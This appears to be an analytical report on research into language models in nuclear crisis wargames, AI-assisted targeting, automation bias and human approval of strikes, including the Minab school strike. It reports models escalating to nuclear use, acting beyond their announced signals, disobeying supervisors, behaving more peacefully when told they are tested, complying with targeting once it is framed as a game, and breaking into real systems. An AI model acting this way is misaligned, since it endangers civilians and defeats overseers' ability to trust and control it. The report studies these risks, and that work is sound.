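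GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only model tested that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind the raters prefer. This was an early sign that training can make a model less likely to escalate.

*Human vs. Machine*, published the same year by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models of that generation could be more aggressive than the human experts in a US–China game, although the game offered no nuclear options. Nobody would buy these models for military planning today, but the method is still in use.

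### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal announced what the model meant to do, but the action could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ran from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

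Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a threat, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

Some games could run for 40 turns, while others had a fixed deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The deadline games had very different winners:

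| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in games without a deadline while its opponents took more and more territory. It beat Claude in all three of their games with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a nuclear strike on a military target, in all eight of its games with a deadline but only one of the six without.

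In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 spent most of the crisis building a reputation for restraint. On turn 19 it ordered several small nuclear strikes on troops, artillery and supply points in the disputed territory. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned the order into an all-out nuclear attack.

Payne's games support his conclusion that a model that looks restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. They are weaker evidence that the deadline itself caused the difference, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that the government faced destruction and had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from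 that of the scenario.

### What the 95% refers to

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of the tournament's games (20 of 21), and that at least one side did so in every game. He also reports that 95% of the games reached the level of tactical nuclear use and 76% reached strategic threats, such as a threat to destroy cities. Other accounts of the tournament disagree about whether the 95% figure refers to nuclear signalling or nuclear use, but Payne gives it for both.

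The rates for individual models are lower, because one side is enough to make a game count. This is how often each model reached each level or went beyond it, as a share of its 14 games:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
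| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high because they include every action from that rung upwards, and two of the higher rungs are threats that a model could make before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne says this happened three times. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

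The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side that made concessions would normally lose territory, which may help explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. But the rules didn't force either side to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

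Threats rarely worked in these games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Public signals were also unreliable. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more extreme actions. If planning software on both sides behaved like this, neither side would have much reason to believe the other's announcement that a strike on a power station was a limited warning.

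### Asking for restraint

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can prevent much of this escalation with simple instructions. They reran the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They ran each version ten times and scored every action from −2 (for steps such as peace talks) to 60 (for nuclear attack).

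| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Adding a short summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Making the model's answers much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking the model to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The eight countries took about six nuclear actions over the ten runs in the unchanged setup, and none when the instruction to think about de-escalation was added. That instruction was only a sentence or two long, and anyone who can write a prompt could add it.

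The score measures only escalation, so a country that surrendered on the first day would do very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. An officer running a campaign against an opponent's refineries wants both to succeed and to avoid a wider war, and might delete an instruction that made the software too cautious. Escalation also continued over the 14 days in every version, though more slowly.

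A model may not follow such instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes another simulation in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it. Elbaum and Panter call restrictions on military use of language models premature, but one small model is limited evidence for that conclusion. Their experiment does show that results from this kind of game depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

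### Different answers to the same question

CSIS and the data company Scale AI tested models without a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models. The benchmark varied which country faced the decision and how the question described the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

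About half of the scenarios were crises in which the model had to recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these recommended only a threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

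These rates look much lower than Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹). To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. So Payne's games did produce more extreme choices, but a small risk per decision also adds up quickly. A campaign against industry that lasted months would involve far more than 31 decisions.

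Pressure also had less effect in the study by Jensen and colleagues. When they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only about 4 percentage points more often, and the largest increase for any model was about 8 points. GPT-5.2 may have changed so much in Payne's deadline games because it had already been losing for many turns, which a single question can't reproduce.

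The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two officers each asked the same question once, only one of them might see a nuclear threat among the recommendations.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the benchmark has no correct answers or human answers to compare with. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

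### Models that know they are being tested

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. Each scenario set five factors to high or low: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model saw all 32 combinations ten times, then ten more times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

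That sentence lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing to go to war. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because success and support at home had less effect on the answers, and there was little sign that civilian deaths generally had more.

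Chupilkin cautions that this doesn't prove deception, but the problem for a military buyer is the same either way. A model that can tell its values are being tested may look much more peaceful in the test than it will be when an officer asks it for a plan.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each made the final decision in an invented conflict in which only their own side had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models also recommended a strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English.

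Crisis simulations may therefore overstate the danger because a model treats nuclear war as a move in a game, or understate it because the model recognises a safety test. Researchers need to vary how they describe the exercise to the model, as Chupilkin did, to find out how much the description affects the result.

### Choosing civilian and dual-use targets

Most of these experiments test how far a model will escalate. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied what it would attack, which is closer to planning a campaign against industry. He adapted Rivera and colleagues' design to an air war between six invented countries, which begins with a large surprise attack. The simulation ran for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn, not counting messages.

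Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. Half of the 30 actions available to the models were strikes. The targets included a weapons factory, which Drinkall classed as military, and five that serve both civilians and armed forces: a bridge, a telecommunications hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station. Others were plainly civilian, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

| Model | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike |
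|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 1.5 | About a third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 17% |

All three models regularly attacked dual-use infrastructure, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. These attacks are not necessarily illegal, but each would need a careful legal assessment. LLaMA struck civilian targets at a higher rate than Gemini, and the difference was statistically significant.

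The models were still much more selective than these totals suggest. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so 17 dual-use strikes were less than 7% of the possible total. Random choices from the menu would have produced about 40. Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. He also has no human results for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the models were worse than human planners.

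The increase in civilian strikes over time is more worrying. They occurred in 2.5% of the first four turns, 11% of the next five and 25% of the last five. The average number of civilian deaths Drinkall expected from a dual-use or civilian strike also rose, from about 17 to 28. The simulations don't show whether the models became less careful or were responding to a war that had become more brutal. In either case, a short test at the start of a campaign could miss a model's worst choices.

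The estimates of deaths are rougher than the counts of strikes. Drinkall based them on the deadliest past attacks on similar targets and gives two versions of the civilian list, one with an airport and the other with a school. The estimate for a power facility is only 10 deaths, which would not include people who died later because a hospital or water system lost power. In a campaign against an electricity grid, those later deaths could be most of the total.

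The problem may persist in newer models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, usually complied when asked to find targets in aerial images, and often targeted civilians. Models that refused at first complied when led to think the task was a game.

### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, think many people have misread this research. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), they call it a "category error" to treat games between models as a substitute for ordinary wargames. Wargames are for studying human judgement, and a game without people provides data only about the models. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, prepare updates between rounds and help analyse what human players said.

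This objection is strong against using Payne's results to predict what leaders in Moscow or Beijing would do, but it matters less for predicting what software would recommend. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reply in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that people and AI will probably make more decisions together, so researchers need to study how the AI behaves under pressure.

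Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats believable, and discuss their doubts in private. Russia's published doctrine, for example, would allow nuclear use in response to attacks that Ukraine has carried out many times. A model trained on public documents would learn about these threats but not about the doubts governments discuss in private.

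League and Dawson suggest that the rules of the game could be responsible instead. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players wrote their own moves, set their own goals, and found ways out of the crisis. They did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

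League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say themselves that the result is only a hint. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because Payne's models chose moves from a list and played for a fixed goal. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players choose from a list or write their own moves, and whether they set their own goals or are given them.

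Existing results suggest that both the choice of model and the design of the game affect how aggressively a model plays. Payne's three models behaved very differently under the same rules, and GPT-5.2 was restrained or ruthless depending on the scenario. If goals turn out to be the main cause of escalation, that would be worrying for AI-run campaigns, because a military would always give its software a goal, such as stopping an opponent's fuel production, and judge the software by whether it succeeded.

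Repeating a game does not remove a model's biases. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model planning attacks on factories might repeat famous bombing campaigns from its training data, even if the opponent's industry worked differently.

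### The model as referee

In some simulations a language model also decides what each attack achieves, and its rulings can affect the result as much as the players do. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI referees rule on 378 actions from nine games, using the same dice rolls each time. Rerunning a referee changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a result from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it could rule freely.

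In a simulated campaign, the referee might decide whether a refinery is out of action for a week or a year, or whether a strike also damages a military network. Either ruling could change the players' next move. Epstein measured how consistent the referees were but not whether they were right, and nobody knows the right answer to most of these questions.

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists five ways wargames run with language models can go wrong, including escalation caused by the referee. Matlin argues that no such game should inform military plans or policy without a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to inspection, that the game is safe for that use. Until a game has one, he would use it only to look for weaknesses in the models.

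### Industry and newer models

Of these simulations, only Drinkall's lists individual industrial targets, and he does not report how often the models bombed the weapons factory, because he counted only strikes on dual-use and civilian targets. The closest option to an industrial strike in Payne's game is a conventional attack on "installations deep in opponent territory". Jensen and colleagues offer only "use of conventional force", which could mean anything from one missile to an invasion. League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves, so they could have attacked industry, but the game was about a border dispute.

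None of these experiments measures how quickly a damaged factory recovers or how a model responds to the recovery. Israel responded to Iran's recovery by repeatedly expanding its target lists. A useful simulation would tell a model that its attacks on an opponent's fuel plants had caused only a few weeks' delay, then record whether it repeated them, attacked the power grid or advised its government to negotiate.

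The most capable public models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, have not played in any published crisis game of this kind. The newest models in Payne's tournament were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Chupilkin included the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but asked them only for a single score.

An informal test shows why it is risky to guess how language models would behave in a crisis. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never ordered the strike in 32 attempts when the civilians on the other side were American, but did so 27 times when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern.

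## How well people supervise automated targeting

If a language model recommends bombing a hospital, a person can prevent the harm by noticing and refusing. The players in the Hoover Institution's wargame relied on this safeguard when they switched on an AI system but kept the order to fire for themselves. This safeguard depends on the person's judgement, and people may accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias) or reject its good advice in favour of their own opinion (algorithm aversion).

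Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a strike on a warehouse because the software labelled it a drone workshop. It can also lead a reviewer to overlook something the software doesn't flag, such as a power station supplying a missile base. A missing warning like that could easily lead to inadvertent escalation. The two experiments described here tested only how people respond to advice they have received, not whether they notice when a warning is missing.

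### Spotting enemy aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn report the largest experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

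After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. Participants answered first, then saw an adviser's recommendation and could keep or change their answer, so any changes show how much the advice influenced them. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right. In some rounds there was no advice.

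People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those with the least were slightly averse to its advice, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an army's target reviewers less careful than they would be with none.

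The evidence about experts is more limited. Only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the sample probably included very few experts. Horowitz and Kahn also assumed that members of the public would perform this task much like soldiers, because the military personnel who identify aircraft are relatively junior.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, checked that assumption by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

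| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of changing to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

When the AI was wrong, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow it. The difference remains in the third row's estimates, which adjust for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Part of the reason could still be that cadets were better at the task. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

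Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. This probably overstates the aversion, because the figures for cadets seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. The figures cover 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets got any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

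Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The description made little difference to the young, educated members of the public. A good reviewer should respond as the cadets did if the description is true, but an exaggerated claim about testing could therefore mislead cadets more than civilians.

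West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the results, though they can't prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career, volunteered for the survey and taken it three years after the public did, by which time many more people had used AI tools.

Three features of the test make it hard to apply these rates to a targeting headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them harder to sway, whereas an officer using Maven starts with the software's proposal on the screen. They also had nothing at stake beyond a few bonus points for the cadets. Finally, the AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate targeting software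 could therefore make its reviewers less alert to the mistakes that remain.

### A hypothetical day of review

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours and have to get through 1,000 proposed targets. That gives them 14,400 minutes in all, or 14.4 minutes per target. If 5% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop 30 of the 50 errors and approve the other 20. In general, with N proposals, an error rate e and a catch rate c,

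wrong strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a catch rate for a real targeting headquarters. But they give a rough idea of what happens when the software speeds up and the number of reviewers stays the same. If reviewers still caught 60% of errors, doubling the proposals would double the wrong strikes. With less time for each proposal, they would probably catch a smaller share. A simple assumption is that each 14.4 minutes of checking finds 60% of the remaining errors, so the share missed after t minutes is 0.4^(t/14.4).

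| Proposals in 12 hours | Minutes for each | Catch rate | Wrong strikes | Wrong strikes if the catch rate stayed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.8 | 84% | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 37% | 63 | 40 |
| 4,000 | 3.6 | 20% | 159 | 80 |

Raising the number of proposals from 1,000 to 4,000 multiplies the number of wrong strikes by eight, even though the software is just as accurate and the reviewers work just as hard. To keep review time at 14.4 minutes per target, the army would need 80 reviewers, which would cancel much of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

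Reviewers also reject correct proposals. If they rejected 10% of the 950 in this case, they would lose 95 good targets while stopping 30 bad ones. Their commander would find that about three in four rejections were mistaken, and might well tell them to approve more.

The assumed 5% error rate could be much too low. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The data is more than two years old and covers recognising objects in images, while a proposed target is normally based on several sources. But it does show how much a system's reliability can vary from one image to the next.

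Reviewers can catch more errors in the same amount of time if they know where the software is weak. In an article reprinted in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), Jules Hurst argues that people who work with an algorithm must know its approximate accuracy in different scenarios. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are among 200 proposals based on cloudy images. If reviewers spend 36 minutes on each of those and 9 minutes on each of the other 800, the total time is the same, but wrong strikes fall from 20 to about 10.

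These totals count only mistaken identifications. A reviewer could correctly confirm that a building is a military communications hub without knowing that it also relays orders to nuclear forces. In the example, a strike on that building would count as a success, although it might alarm the opponent more than all 20 mistaken strikes.

### Overruling the machine and obeying it

Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of a person who caught a machine's error. In 1983, the Soviet officer dismissed an early-warning system's report of an American nuclear attack. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and he would have expected far more in a real attack. Horowitz worries that automation bias could lead a future officer in Petrov's position to assume that the machine was right. An AI warning system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly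 any real ones, so it might have flaws that nobody discovers until a crisis.

Petrov was in a better position to catch an error than a target reviewer is. He had a single alarm to consider, and it was for an extraordinary event. A reviewer who has already approved fifty plausible targets that day has little reason to be suspicious of the next one. Petrov also prevented a disaster by not passing on a warning, whereas a reviewer in a bombing campaign has to interrupt a process that usually ends in a strike.

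Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq in 2003 accepted their machine's errors. The Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to two accidents in which batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice also favoured the automatic settings, and better-trained operators might still have followed it, so automation bias explains only part of what happened. As Kahn and colleagues point out, if standing procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior officers.

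Distrust of automated systems can also cause deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information and shot the aircraft down. An army that responded to the Patriot accidents by teaching its operators to doubt their machines could make more mistakes like this one.

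### The threshold behind Lavender

In Gaza, Israel has used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected fighters. Early reports about Lavender said officers had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under Israeli rules of engagement. Outsiders can't check either account properly because the records are secret.

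If Kahn and colleagues are right, giving reviewers more time would not have solved the problem. When a commander lets the software recommend people on weaker evidence, the list gets longer and a larger share of it is wrong. A reviewer who applies the same standard will approve many of those names without breaking any rule. In the hypothetical day of review, raising the error rate from 5% to 10% doubles wrong strikes from 20 to 40, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

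A campaign against industry would need a similar threshold. A commander would have to decide how high the software's confidence must be that a machine shop makes missile parts and not tractor parts. Once the obvious arms factories were destroyed, the commander would face pressure to accept weaker evidence to avoid running out of targets.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

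The school building had once been part of a military base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that workers fenced it off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, still labelled the building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command.

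People had several chances to correct this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note got lost between systems that did not share information. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the later checks. The base was probably on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The school also appeared in public Iranian business listings.

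A July 2026 Bosnian news report, Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila*, is more damning. It says that senior commanders knowingly bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was out of date. If that is true, this part of the failure was the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode a correct computer warning, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

Accounts of AI's role have changed since the spring. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources said AI would probably have avoided the error, since it could have compared the images or found the school online. But Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.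 In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, reports that these officials listed four causes, which were over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline exaggerates because it mentions only the first.

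These accounts conflict less than the argument over humans and AI suggests. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. If the database listed the building as military, Maven could have recommended it without making any error of its own, and the recommendation could have made an old record look like a new finding. The outdated record is the best-supported cause, since nearly every account includes it. The claim that people relied too much on AI is credible but weaker, because it rests on anonymous descriptions of a review that nobody outside the government can read.

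A fixed site on a decades-old list could have been checked carefully at any point in the months before the war, so lack of time on the day is not a good excuse. The staff cuts, which according to Erfan fell on the office responsible for protecting civilians, may have mattered more than the speed of the software.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, human oversight failed because that person relied on the same bad record as the machine. More review time would prevent few such errors. If 10 of the 50 wrong proposals in the hypothetical example were based on records that looked correct, reviewers who checked only those records would approve all 10, however long they took.

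The Pentagon has apparently still not released the final report of its investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported the first big push for its release in July. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cited an October Bloomberg story that top Pentagon officials intended to hold the report back until after the November elections.

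Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that looks for new fences and playgrounds could well have saved the school. But a reviewer who knows that AI has already checked the intelligence may look at it less closely, and a checking system that draws on the same database as Maven could repeat Maven's mistakes. An AI system can also discount correct evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests after discounting signs that the targets were real.

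Attacks on industrial sites could involve many errors like the one at Minab. Factories change owners and products, and a long campaign speeds up such changes. German manufacturers, for example, moved production out of bombed plants. After a few months, a target list could be full of empty workshops and buildings that now shelter displaced families, while the machinery that used to be there is running somewhere else.

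### The errors that reviewers stop

Armed forces seldom publish the mistakes their reviewers catch. The public learned about Petrov only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and an officer who removes a school from a target list today doesn't make the news. Published incidents are therefore mostly failures, so they can show how review goes wrong but not how often it does.

The published totals of targets struck in Iran aren't enough to judge how well people supervised the targeting. Nobody outside the government knows how many proposals reviewers rejected, how many of those rejections were right, or how many wrong strikes hit buildings that happened to be empty. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that people might be unable to keep up with them. They may be right, but their impression can't be confirmed without those numbers.

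A military could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by adding false targets to their queue without identifying them, and stopping the process before any order goes out. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 false targets, their true catch rate would probably be between about 50% and 70%. The test would be useful only if the false targets resembled real mistakes. An obviously mislabelled hospital would be too easy to catch, whereas a former barracks with an old but official-looking record would test whether reviewers ever look beyond what the system shows them.

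## The arguments and rules on human approval of strikes

Human review did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. Governments disagree about how strictly to require such review. Many want a binding international rule requiring human control of autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia have resisted one. In a campaign against industry, human approval also has a legal purpose, because many targets are lawful only in some circumstances.

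### When a factory is a lawful target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. An attacker may bomb a factory or power station only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A tank factory easily passes both tests, and a refinery that fuels both tanks and ambulances may pass too. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker expects civilian deaths and damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Most lawyers regard arms workers as civilians, so their deaths count as well.

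The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts a similar two-part test. Its law of war manual interprets the first part more broadly, to include objects that help an opponent sustain a war as well as fight it. On that reading, an American commander could bomb a refinery that only exports fuel, because the revenue pays for weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, rejects this reading. Targeting software could apply either reading, but someone has to choose one before the software ranks any sites. The broader reading could add hundreds of targets to the list.

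In 2024 the International Criminal Court applied the rules to an electricity grid when it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile attacks on Ukraine's power system. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the attacks had targeted civilian objects. They thought the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive even if some of the sites were military targets. None of the four has stood trial.

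### The case for approval

Supporters of human approval argue that these tests require judgement. Software can estimate how many people work a night shift, but there is no formula for how much lost diesel would justify their deaths. Opponents answer that a commander can make that judgement in advance, for example by forbidding any attack likely to kill more than five civilians. A fixed limit would work for routine cases, but it would be the same for a half-idle tyre plant as for the army's last source of fuel, even though the law would allow much less civilian harm in an attack on the tyre plant.

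Human approval also makes it clearer who is responsible for a strike. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN negotiating draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". But the reviewer may be blamed for failures that began elsewhere. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who had a few minutes to approve a strike shouldn't be the only person to answer for a bad database or for a commander who set the threshold too low. Approval helps accountability only if investigators also look at the people who designed the process.

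A third argument is that waiting for approval gives leaders time to stop a conflict from escalating. However, an officer who checks hundreds of targets a week is in a poor position to do this, because the officer can compare a building with its file but probably knows little about the opponent's nuclear forces or about secret peace talks. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War, so he and his advisers reviewed lists of proposed targets themselves, often over lunch on Tuesdays. American air commanders complained that this made the bombing ineffective. China sent support troops to North Vietnam but never joined the ground war, though nobody can show that Johnson's review of targets was the reason.

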